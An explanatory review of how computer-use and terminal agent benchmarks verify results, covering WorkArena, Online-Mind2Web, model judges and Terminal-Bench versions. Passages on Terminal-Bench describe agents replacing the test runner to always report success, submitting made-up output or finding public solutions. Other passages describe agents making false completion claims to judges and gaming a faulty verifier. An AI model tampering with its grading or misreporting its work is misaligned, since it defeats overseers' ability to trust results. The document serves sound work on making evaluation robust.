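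Free-text answers take much more work to check, as WorkArena's knowledge-base task shows. The articles contain planted facts, such as the address "42, Pizza street, New York, USA". GPT-4 wrote ten other acceptable versions of each answer, including "#42 Pizza Street, New York, U.S.", and people inspected the results. A correct reply that matches none of these versions could still fail. The dashboard tasks require only that the reply contain the key numbers and labels, so they share the weakness of WebArena's required-phrases check. In practice the verdicts seem fairly reliable, since an audit of 24 recorded WorkArena failures found none that should have been a pass.

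But failures can't show what a check on one record misses, because an agent that did damage along the way, such as closing a colleague's ticket, would still pass, as with WebArena's forum posts. To catch such damage, a verifier needs explicit conditions about what must stay the same, as some desktop tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have. Bellibatlu and colleagues call these conditions frame clauses, and wrote some for the tools in other benchmarks. The documentation for a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line didn't specify what should remain unchanged, so they had to decide themselves. Requiring the whole database to stay identical wouldn't work, since business software updates logs and timestamps by itself.

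### WorkArena++: longer workflows

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) combines such small tasks into 341 workflows, for example creating an account for a new employee, ordering a laptop and assigning it to that person. It also combines the simpler tasks' verifiers and reference solutions to make those for the workflows. Each task runs in a new user account, which the software deletes afterwards, so that one agent's display settings don't affect the next run.

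Every workflow comes in two versions, which makes 682 tasks. At level L2, the agent gets the steps in a message. For one expense task, it has to open the list of expense lines, filter it by a given tag and delete the lines with duplicate descriptions, keeping one. At level L3, the message says only "Please complete the following task". The agent has to read a ticket on the screen, find the company's article on expense rules and work out the steps from there. It must also mark the ticket as complete. (The 33 original tasks are now called L1.)

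In late 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 235 tasks from each level. It completed 92 tasks (39.1%) on L2 but only one (0.4%) on L3. These scores are too old to be a good guide to current agents, but they show how much the form of the instructions can affect performance when the workflows and the kind of verifier are the same.

Some workflows are deliberately impossible, for example because a form lacks a field the agent is supposed to fill. In some of these, the agent must also explain why, for instance by naming the missing field.

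People passed 93.9% of a sample of 98 tasks. On the same sample, GPT-4o passed 2.1% of the L2 tasks and none of the L3 tasks. The 15 participants had half an hour of training, no limit on the number of actions and a display that showed whether the task was solved. Most of them set their ticket to "Closed - Complete" without clicking "Update" to save it, so the verifier correctly counted the task as unfinished. The organisers gave everyone a hint about this, and it didn't happen again.

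### AgentProofBench: comparing before and after

To detect unwanted changes, a verifier needs a record of the data from before the run. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers that read saved states from before and after the run. The benchmark has 97 tasks on copies of four services: the issue tracker Linear, the chat service Slack, the file store Box and a calendar. Language models wrote the verifier programs, which is faster but riskier than having people write them.

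The main experiment tested whether a verifier still works when the instruction stays the same and the data changes. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote two verifiers for each of 48 tasks, with access to one starting state. Ning and colleagues then froze the verifiers and ran them on other starting states. Of Flash's 96 verifiers, 89 judged every result in the main test correctly on the original data and 83 did so on the changed data. Of Pro's 96, 83 did so on the original data and 81 on the changed data.

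The false passes arose in several ways:

- **An old answer repeated.** A verifier may store the identifier of, say, the Backend team. If that name belongs to a different team in the new data, the verifier accepts work assigned to the old one. When the researchers replayed results that had been right for the original data but were wrong for the changed data, 6 of Flash's 96 verifiers and 5 of Pro's accepted them.
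- **An initial value not preserved.** One instruction is to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep its initial status. The status was "Active" when Pro wrote the verifier and "Dormant" in the changed data. One of Pro's verifiers had "Active" written into it, so it passed an agent that changed the status and failed one that correctly left it alone.
- **An item left out.** A task on Box covers all JSON files with a certain structure. One verifier recognised only eight of the nine files that qualified, and therefore passed a result that omitted the ninth.

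WorkArena's verifiers must also work across many instances, since a single task can have 1,000. Running the benchmark's reference solutions can show that a verifier wrongly rejects a correct result, but not that it wrongly accepts an incorrect one, because the solutions produce correct results.

Ning and colleagues also compared the programs with a model judge that could query the same two states. For tasks about sets of items, they planted errors in correct results. Flash's programs accepted 3.5% of these faulty results, compared with 31.7% for Flash as a judge. But the programs also accepted only 77.8% of the correct results, compared with 98.6% for the judge. The judge did better overall on the results of ordinary agent runs, where its accuracy, averaged across correct and incorrect results, was 99.0%, compared with 92.1% for the programs. The judge was weak mainly at spotting planted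 errors, which may not resemble agents' ordinary mistakes.

Even with structured data, of 149 correct results that the programs wrongly rejected, 109 failed because of how a value or identifier was represented. Another nine failed a check for side effects because it required something to stay unchanged that the instruction hadn't asked the agent to preserve.

Wrong verdicts do further damage when an agent acts on them. In one run, an agent correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the verifier rejected the work. The agent was told only that the result hadn't been accepted, so it moved two issues to the old team, and the verifier then passed the work. Across 44 unfinished runs, agents that continued under such verifiers delivered correct work in 33, while agents that got no verdict, only a message to keep checking their work, did so in 42.

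## Online-Mind2Web: live websites judged by people and models

WebArena and WorkArena can check an agent's work by looking at the site's stored data, because the tester either runs the site or has an account that can query its records. Online-Mind2Web sends agents to 136 real websites, where the tester sees only what any visitor sees. If an agent adds a jacket to a shop's basket, only the shop can read the database that records it. The tester also can't restore a live site to a saved state after a run.

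Live pages also change, which makes reference answers and expected addresses unreliable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web in *An Illusion of Progress?* after finding that 47% of 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. Many sites also block automated visitors, often with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. An agent that gets blocked fails the task regardless of its abilities.

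### AssistantBench: questions with fixed answers

One solution is to ask only questions whose answers stay the same. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) has 214 questions that take a person at least several minutes of browsing, with answers spread over 258 websites. One question is which Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix in the US has the highest IMDb rating. The team removed questions whose answers would soon change and added dates to others. This excludes questions about current prices and any task where the agent has to do something other than find information.

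The verifier compares the agent's answer with a reference and gives partial credit. For text, it measures how many words the two share. For a number, with *A* as the reference and *A*′ as the agent's answer, the score is

max{ 0, 1 − log₁₀( max(*A*, *A*′) / min(*A*, *A*′) ) }

If the reference is $1,000 and the agent answers $500, the ratio is 2 and the score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. An answer of $100 or $10,000 scores zero. An AssistantBench score therefore isn't a pass rate. The best GPT-4 Turbo system in the original tests scored 25.2%, but it matched the reference exactly on only 9.9% of the questions.

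That system was a web agent that fell back on the model's memory when browsing produced no answer. A correct answer is weak evidence that an agent can browse, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2% with no web access, while the web agent without the fallback scored 11.1%.

AssistantBench is also affected by blocked pages and dead search engines, which account for 5 of the 23 recorded failures that Dong and colleagues audited. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project that runs many models under common conditions, used only 33 of the AssistantBench questions, so each question is worth about three percentage points of a model's score.

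### WebVoyager: a model reads the screenshots

GPT-4 Turbo generated most of the 643 tasks in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which cover 15 well-known sites, including Amazon and Booking. Only 22.3% of the tasks had a stable answer that the team could list in full, so they used GPT-4V as a judge, giving it the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots. On 300 runs, GPT-4V agreed with people 75.3% of the time when given only the last screenshot and 85.3% when given all of them.

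The choice of judge affected the scores. The agent built on GPT-4V scored 57.1% with GPT-4V as judge and 63.0% with GPT-4o. The agent built on Claude 3 Opus ranked first with Claude 3 Opus as judge and last with the other two judges.

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected that many of its tasks needed little browsing, so they built an agent that could only type a query into Google and open a result. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web.

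### 300 tasks with human verdicts

For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues kept 167 tasks from the original Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, took 34 from a later version called Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked and sites with strong bot protection. Tasks that take a person up to 5 steps count as easy, 6 to 10 as medium and 11 or more as hard. When a task stops working, the team plans to replace it with one of similar difficulty, so scores from different years may cover slightly different tasks.

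In the first tests, each agent started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people reviewed the actions and screenshots of every run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator passed 61.3% of the tasks (about ±5.5 points), and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 passed 56.3%. The other four agents passed between 28.0% and 30.7%. They included Browser Use, whose developers had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager, and SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

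This drop shows that the WebVoyager scores were a poor guide to performance on a wider range of sites. It is unclear from the drop alone how much lenient judging raised those scores, because the new tasks were also harder and agents weren't allowed to use search shortcuts. Even Operator had trouble with ordinary controls. Mistakes in filtering and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range, made up 57.7% of its errors.

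### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Reading 1,800 runs by hand is slow, so Xue and colleagues also developed a model judge, WebJudge. A hypothetical task it might judge is to find used cars under $20,000 within 50 miles of Columbus, sorted by mileage.

1. The judge model reads the task and lists its key requirements, which here are the price limit, the distance and the sort order.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. It might give the site's homepage a 1 and the filtered results a 5. Only screenshots at or above a set threshold go forward.
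3. It reads the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

The second step is a compromise between giving the judge only the last screenshot and giving it every screenshot. The last one may not show a filter set earlier, but the full set may be too much for the judge to process, since Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots.

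WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final message, because false claims in those messages had often misled WebVoyager's judge. On tasks that ask for information, however, an agent that opens the right page but reports the wrong price could still pass.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdicts on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's method with the same model. WebJudge's overall scores were closer to the human ones than that agreement might suggest, because false passes and false failures partly cancel. For Operator, it disagreed with people on 16.3% of runs, or about 49, but its score of 58.3% was only nine tasks below the human score of 61.3%. Together, these differences imply about 29 false failures and 20 false passes.

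### Judges and programmed checks against experts

*Precision* and *recall* help describe a judge's errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 40 succeed, and a judge passes 50 runs, including 35 of the successful ones. Precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded, here 35 of 50, or 70%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed, here 35 of 40, or 87.5%. The judge also passed 15 of the 60 failed runs, a false-pass rate of 25%.

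Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. If a weaker agent succeeded in only 10 of 100 runs, the same judge would pass about 9 of the successes and 22 or 23 of the failures. Its precision would be only 28%, even though its error rates on successes and failures would be unchanged.

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) used these measures to compare 12 model judges with experts. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four models on WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. For AssistantBench, they had to replace the default search engine because its homepage blocked automated browsers. Six web-agent researchers labelled the trajectories. On a subset that two of them labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

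The most precise model judge, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree of the final page, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The benchmarks' own programmed checks had higher precision, 83.8%, but their recall was 55.9%, meaning they rejected 44% of the successful runs. For example, WebArena's exact match failed an agent that gave the correct answer, "Acadia National Park", in a full sentence.

These errors changed the scores considerably. On WebArena, GPT-4o's success rate as an agent was 42.3% according to the experts, 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge and 25.6% according to the programmed checks. The checks also ranked GPT-4o below Qwen2.5-VL, while the experts ranked it above.

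Many of the judges' false passes happened because they accepted the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket but never bought it, yet the judge wrote that the purchase was complete. Judges were even worse at detecting unwanted side effects. A judge based on GPT-4o mini was right only about 7% of the time when it reported one.

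### Stricter judges in 2026

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which is designed to accept less without evidence. It writes its list of requirements from the task alone, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. For each requirement, it then rates every screenshot and selects the best evidence. It scores the requirements once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots, which helps expose unsupported claims. A separate check looks for side effects, such as an extra item in the basket.

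The verifier also evaluates the agent's conduct and the outcome separately, which helps distinguish agents blocked by a live site from incompetent ones. For example, an agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall can get full marks for conduct even though it fails on the outcome.

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges' verdicts with human verdicts on the outcomes of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106 on Online-Mind2Web. The table gives the share of failed runs that each judge passed and the share of successful runs that it failed.

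| Judge and its model | False passes, in-house set | False failures, in-house set | False passes, outside set | False failures, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

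Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter, but they also rejected more successful runs. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false passes on both sets. The outside set is the fairer test because the verifier's designers used the in-house set to refine it. However, the published accuracy figures imply that only about 18 of the 106 outside runs were successful, so the 31% represents five or six runs.

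The human labels are also open to doubt. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators reversed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed real errors at first or deferred to a confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had passed and, using their own guidelines, rejected 8.

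Rescoring existing runs with the verifier lowered GPT-5's success rate from 90.6% to 71.0% on WebVoyager and from 62.0% to 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web. Fara-7B's score on WebVoyager fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. But if the verifier rejects 31% of good runs, even a perfect agent would score only 69%, so GPT-5's 71.0% doesn't establish that its original WebVoyager score was too high. The evidence that Fara-7B's original score was too high is much stronger, because correcting for the error rates in the outside test would raise its new score only to about 49%, still far below 74.6%.

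A broader test suggests that false passes are a general problem. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs from live websites, desktops and phones. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge at 89.7%, but it reached only 69.7% on 284 hard cases. About 70% of those cases were failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have done about as well. Across all the judges, false passes outnumbered false failures by three to one.

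The judges relied heavily on what the agents wrote. Removing the text of the agents' thoughts and actions lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judges received made less than half a point of difference. A majority vote of the best three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

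In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared four judging methods that all used the same Gemini model. On recorded WebArena runs, their accuracy ranged from 75.4% to 82.7%. The best method, VeriCUA, is an agent that searches the recording for evidence and can also inspect files and databases when it has access to the machine. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, it passed 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary model judge. It was undecided on 22% of the runs, though, and the comparison counts those as failures. On a live website, it wouldn't have access to the server's records.

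### Odysseys: one verdict per requirement

Longer tasks make a single verdict harder to reach. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 live-web tasks that involve several sites, many based on volunteers' browsing histories. In one, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York, enter them in a spreadsheet and keep each surgeon's profile open in a tab. The tasks mostly involve searching and comparing rather than completing purchases, to avoid real-world consequences.

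The tasks have 1,225 requirements in total, an average of 6.1 per task. A Gemini model judges each requirement separately, using all the screenshots and actions. The two main results are binary completion (the share of tasks in which every requirement was met) and a partial score (the average share of a task's requirements met).

Jang and colleagues compared this method with people's verdicts on 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. For whole tasks, it agreed with people 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the single-verdict judge from Online-Mind2Web. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the people rated the same list of requirements that it used. If the list omitted something the task asked for, the people and the method might both miss it.

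Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 44.5% binary completion and a 68.9% partial score, compared with 33.5% and 55.4% for GPT-5.4. Opus completed 97.8% of the easy tasks but 11.0% of the hard ones, so an overall score depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks.

Opus used up its budget of 100 model calls on 39% of the tasks. It sent one action per call, while GPT-5.4 averaged two.

In practice, the agents also had more than a mouse and keyboard, since they worked on a full Linux desktop and could send actions as Python code. In the surgeon task, GPT-5.4 wrote the whole table in code and pasted it into the spreadsheet in one step. In 23 runs, it opened a page's source code to find product details that the page hadn't displayed properly. As with the command-line CSV export, a pass reached this way doesn't show that the agent could use the interface.

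### Recent scores on Online-Mind2Web

In April 2026, Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page listed Browser Use Cloud first with 97.0%. It also listed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.53%. Browser Use and OpenAI used different judges, and Steel.dev warns against comparing their scores directly.

Browser Use built its own judge, an agent based on Anthropic's software. In Browser Use's comparison, the Opus 4.6 agent scores 86% and another system, TinyFish, scores 81%, while Steel.dev lists them at 90.53% and 90.0%. Differences of this size can change the order of the leading systems.

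Scores also depend on the harness. On Princeton's leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 42.33% with the *SeeAct* harness. Rosset and colleagues report 62.0% for GPT-5 from Online-Mind2Web's own judge, but they used a harness that draws numbered boxes on the screenshots and scored only 276 of the 300 tasks.

Differences in judging alone probably can't explain the rise from Operator's 61.3% to more than 90%. The gap between 93% and 97% is much harder to interpret, because it amounts to 12 tasks and the experts in Lù and colleagues' study disagreed on about one verdict in ten.

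## Terminal-Bench: command-line work checked by tests

Terminal-Bench tasks are command-line jobs such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. The tester controls the whole machine, unlike the tester of a live website, so a program can inspect every file the agent leaves behind. Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a research nonprofit, led the first release, with 80 tasks, in May 2025. The maintainers have revised the benchmark several times since, and in their notes on each version they describe in unusual detail how tests can give the wrong result.

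### The parts of a task

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as a folder with four main parts: a text file with instructions in ordinary language, a Docker container with the files and programs the agent starts with, a test suite, and a reference solution script. Version 2.0, from November 2025, has 89 tasks written by hand in fields including software engineering, security and scientific computing.

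With that version, the Terminal-Bench team also released Harbor, software that runs the containers and works with any agent that can be installed in one. Many leaderboard entries therefore pair a model with its developer's own harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The team also supplies Terminus 2, a harness that works the same way with every model. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes it as a loop that sends keystrokes to a persistent terminal session through tmux, a program that keeps such sessions open. At each turn, the model reads the text in the terminal and decides which keys to press. A program started in one turn keeps running into the next, so the agent can respond to its prompts or stop it with Ctrl+C.

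### What a shell leaves out and what it allows

An agent in a terminal observes only text, but its action space is the broadest of any benchmark described so far. A WebArena agent picks from a short list of actions, while an agent with a shell can write and run a program to do things that aren't on the list. The restriction to text still allows tasks that call for CAD files (digital designs of physical parts) or music scores, as some in version 3.0 do. An agent that can't look at the part it has designed can still write a program to measure it.

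This freedom makes it hard to tell which skill a pass demonstrates. The task bn-fit-modify, for example, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that some models begin by installing the standard Python libraries for data science, while others write the mathematics from scratch. Either approach can pass, so a pass may show knowledge of the right tools or of the method itself.

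### One task from instruction to tests

In an invented version of the CSV export task, the task's author puts `budget.xlsx` in the container's `/app` folder and writes the instruction "Save the Costs sheet of /app/budget.xlsx as /app/costs.csv".

The agent exports the sheet with a few lines of Python and stops, and the tests run. The first checks that costs.csv exists, the second that it has 48 rows below the header, and the third that the amounts add up to 18,240.50. All three follow from the instruction and the workbook. Suppose the author has also added a fourth test, which requires dates in the form 2026-03-31. The instruction doesn't specify a date format, and the workbook displays dates as 31/03/2026. The Python library pandas happens to write dates in the required form, so this agent passes. Another agent might use LibreOffice, which keeps the displayed form, and fail with a file that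 most people would accept.

Running the reference solution wouldn't reveal the problem, because its author knew about the date format and wrote a solution that passes. A passing reference solution shows that the tests can be satisfied, but not that a reader could work out what they require from the instruction.

### Version 2.1: repairs to 28 of 89 tasks

A real task, query-optimize, had this kind of fault. Its instruction specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required output for Spark SQL, a different system with its own SQL dialect, so an agent could fail by following the instruction. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which uses PostgreSQL throughout that task and changes 27 others.

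The team sorted the faults into three groups. Nine tasks relied on something from the internet that had changed since the release. A saved container can't prevent this if the agent has to download a package while it works. Another eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. The remaining faults were mismatches between instructions and tests, as in query-optimize.

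Most of the agents the team retested scored higher on the repaired version. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points. If the whole gain came from the 28 changed tasks, its pass rate on them rose by about 38 points. Agents also passed several tasks that none had passed before, leaving no unsolved tasks in version 2.1.

The faults affected the agents' ranking much less than their scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions in *Benchmarks as Software* and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. They also found that 28.8% of the tokens used in failed runs on the changed tasks went into work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable. Version 2.0 was therefore fairly reliable for comparing agents, but it underestimated how much of the work they could do.

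### Memory and time limits

Anthropic measured how much memory and processing power can affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by running one Claude model under six resource settings, with the same harness and tasks. In the strictest setting, each container got exactly the resources recommended for its task, and the system shut it down if it exceeded them even briefly. The most generous setting had no cap, and its pass rate was 6 percentage points higher.

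This gain had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Technical errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the pass rate barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the pass rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent can install the data-science libraries if it has enough memory, but under a strict limit the container runs out before the agent has written any of its solution. Anthropic concludes that leads of less than 3 points deserve scepticism unless the resource settings are known to match.

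Time limits can have an even larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues found that switching an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its pass rate on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 percentage points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the model could do the work in Terminus 2 but not within the original time limit.

The gap isn't always this wide. On the official leaderboard for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Harnesses can also differ greatly in how much text the model reads and writes. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from a related set, Terminal-Bench Pro. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as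 another. Under a tight time limit, a difference that large could easily affect pass rates.

### Version 3.0: tests in a separate container

A shell also gives an agent the means to interfere with its own grading. In earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, the tests ran in the same container the agent had worked in, so an agent could, for instance, replace the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success. A WebArena agent can't get that kind of access to the verifier through a web page.

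Version 3.0, released in July 2026 with 74 new tasks, runs the agent and the tests in separate containers. When the agent stops, Harbor copies out the files the task requires, saves them and puts them in the test container. The agent never has access to that container, so changes to programs or settings in its own container can't affect the verdict. In the CSV example, the verifier would receive only costs.csv.

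This arrangement also lets the team regrade old runs. If the test for the date format turned out to be unfair, the team could remove it and apply the remaining tests to every saved costs.csv without rerunning the agents. WebArena Verified's saved traffic logs also allow regrading. But a new test can use only what Harbor saved. If the test had to check whether the agent had left budget.xlsx unchanged, and nobody had saved the workbook, the team would have to rerun the agents.

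The Terminal-Bench team lists many file types for results, including database snapshots, trained models, chip designs, formal proofs and images of entire virtual machines. With a database snapshot, the verifier can test what the agent did to a running service after the service has stopped.

The separation doesn't stop an agent from submitting output that passes the tests when it hasn't solved the task itself. If the tests for costs.csv checked only the number of rows, a file with 48 made-up rows would pass. An agent might also find a solution online, since version 3.0 gives it full internet access. The team reasons that agents show their abilities best when they have all their usual tools. It tells agents not to look for solutions or hints to the particular task, and describes this instruction as surprisingly effective. But an instruction is a weaker safeguard than a blocked connection, and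 the team later removed two tasks because solutions had become public. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks to measure how often agents take them.

### How a task gets accepted

Each task goes through several rounds of review before it enters the benchmark. *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a Snorkel AI article by Justin Bauer, one of the reviewers, explains what each check is for.

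Automated checks confirm that the files are correctly formatted and that the verifier downloads nothing while it runs, which removes one source of the faults in version 2.0. One of the 35 criteria in a rubric is whether a reader could derive the tests from the instruction alone. The date test in the CSV example would fail this criterion. The reference solution must then get full marks, and a run that does nothing must get zero.

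Leading agents then attempt the task, and reviewers read the trajectories to see whether failures come from a lack of ability or from an unclear instruction. In a separate trial, agents are told to cheat. If one succeeds, the task's author often has to rewrite the tests. Even if none succeeds, the task may still have a loophole.

Some faulty tasks still got through. After the set was complete, Bauer checked whether the hardest tasks were possible and found that a few weren't. In some, the instruction conflicted with the tests. In others, the time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumed. Bauer also ran tasks in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run had missed.

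### Version 4.0 and its numbering

In August 2026, the team released version 4.0, which mainly repairs version 3.0. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study of resource limits, devised the method for setting the new limits. The team first ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose limits low enough to be practical but high enough not to change the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. A pass on version 4.0 is therefore better evidence that an agent can do the work, but weaker evidence of its speed.

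The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, which left 66. Two were too easy, because every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Two had public solutions, two had faults that the team couldn't fix, and models refused to do the other two. The team also repaired 19 tasks (Snorkel AI counts 20).

Most of the remaining errors now come from refusals and from runs that exceed the limit on a model's output, neither of which is quite a lack of ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, have the same weights, but when one of Fable 5's safety filters detects a problem, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. According to R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The difference is about three tasks, and R&D World attributes such gaps to the filters.

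The team calls the new release 4.0 instead of 3.1 because of a numbering scheme that it borrowed from software. Each part of the number tells users what to do with old results:

- **First number: rerun.** The tasks, instructions, tools or resources have changed, so agents have to try again.
- **Second number: regrade.** Only the verifiers have changed, so it is enough to run the new tests on saved outputs.
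- **Third number: reuse.** The changes affect only such things as documentation, and old scores still stand.

Version 2.1 predates the current versioning rules. It changed instructions and resources, so under those rules it would have been version 3.0. Version 4.1 follows the rules and has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, with updated verifiers. If a saved set of outputs scores differently on those two versions, the cause must be the grading.

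### The same models on three versions

The table gives pass rates for six models. The first two columns come from the Terminal-Bench team and the third from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
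| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on version 2.1. The drop is too large to be chance, as the sampling margins are about ±8 points for version 2.1 and ±11 for 3.0. The model was the same, but the tasks in 3.0 were harder and more varied. Reviewers tested them on leading agents and pushed for more difficulty before accepting them, so scores will be low at first.

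The work in version 3.0 is longer and more specialised, so passing tasks in version 2.1 didn't show that Fable 5 could do it. The drop therefore isn't evidence that false passes inflated the score on version 2.1, where Fable 5 may have earned nearly all of its passes.

The results for version 4.0 show that problems with the benchmark partly caused the low scores on version 3.0. Fable 5 passed an average of 25 of 74 tasks (33.8%) on version 3.0 and about 29 of 66 on version 4.0. Removing tasks can't add passes, so the four or so extra must come from the repaired tasks, the larger limits or chance. Chance alone is unlikely because the published margin between runs is only ±3.8 points, or about two and a half tasks.

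These changes also affected comparisons between models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on version 3.0, at 33.8% and 34.4%, but Fable 5 led on version 4.0, at 44.5% to 37.3%. Fable 5 had used about twice as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.0, so it may have benefited more from the extra time. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower on version 4.0 than on version 3.0 despite the longer time limit. It often hit its output cap, and the team says a higher setting, which they hadn't turned on, might have helped.

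The harder versions separate models whose scores had become nearly equal on the older one. By October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77%, both using the Terminus 2 harness. On version 4.0, using their developers' own harnesses, they scored 64.8% and 37.3%. Almost all of the gap on version 4.0 came from tasks that version 2.1 didn't contain.

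In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between first and third place is about two tasks, so the order means little. The leading models now pass roughly two thirds of the tasks, while Fable 5, released in June, had passed fewer than half. Models with the same score can differ widely in cost. On Snorkel AI's October leaderboard, a full run cost about $3,300 with GPT-6 Astra and $600 with GPT-6.1 Sol, though both scored 58.2%.

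### TerminalWorld: tasks from recorded sessions

Tasks that experts write for a hard benchmark may be ones that few people do. For *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead started with 80,870 recordings from asciinema, a website where developers share their terminal sessions. They discarded recordings with private data, dangerous commands or full-screen programs such as text editors, along with many that were too short or impossible to reproduce.

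A language model turned each remaining recording into an instruction and a clean script of its commands. The script became the reference solution, and the instruction had to describe the result without revealing the commands. An agent then built a container in which the script worked, compared the files before and after the script ran, and wrote tests for the changes.

The agent validated the tests by running the full reference solution, which had to pass, and doing an empty run, which had to fail every test. It also ran versions of the solution with some commands removed, each of which had to fail at least one test. These versions can reveal false passes on half-finished work, which an empty run can't, but they cover only mistakes that come from leaving out a command.

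The process produced 1,530 tasks. Human reviewers judged 90.7% of a sample of 150 to be faithful to the original recording. The main comparison used 200 hand-checked tasks, selected to favour longer ones with specialised tools. All eight models ran in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 62.5%, and the other seven scored between 49.0% and 57.5%.

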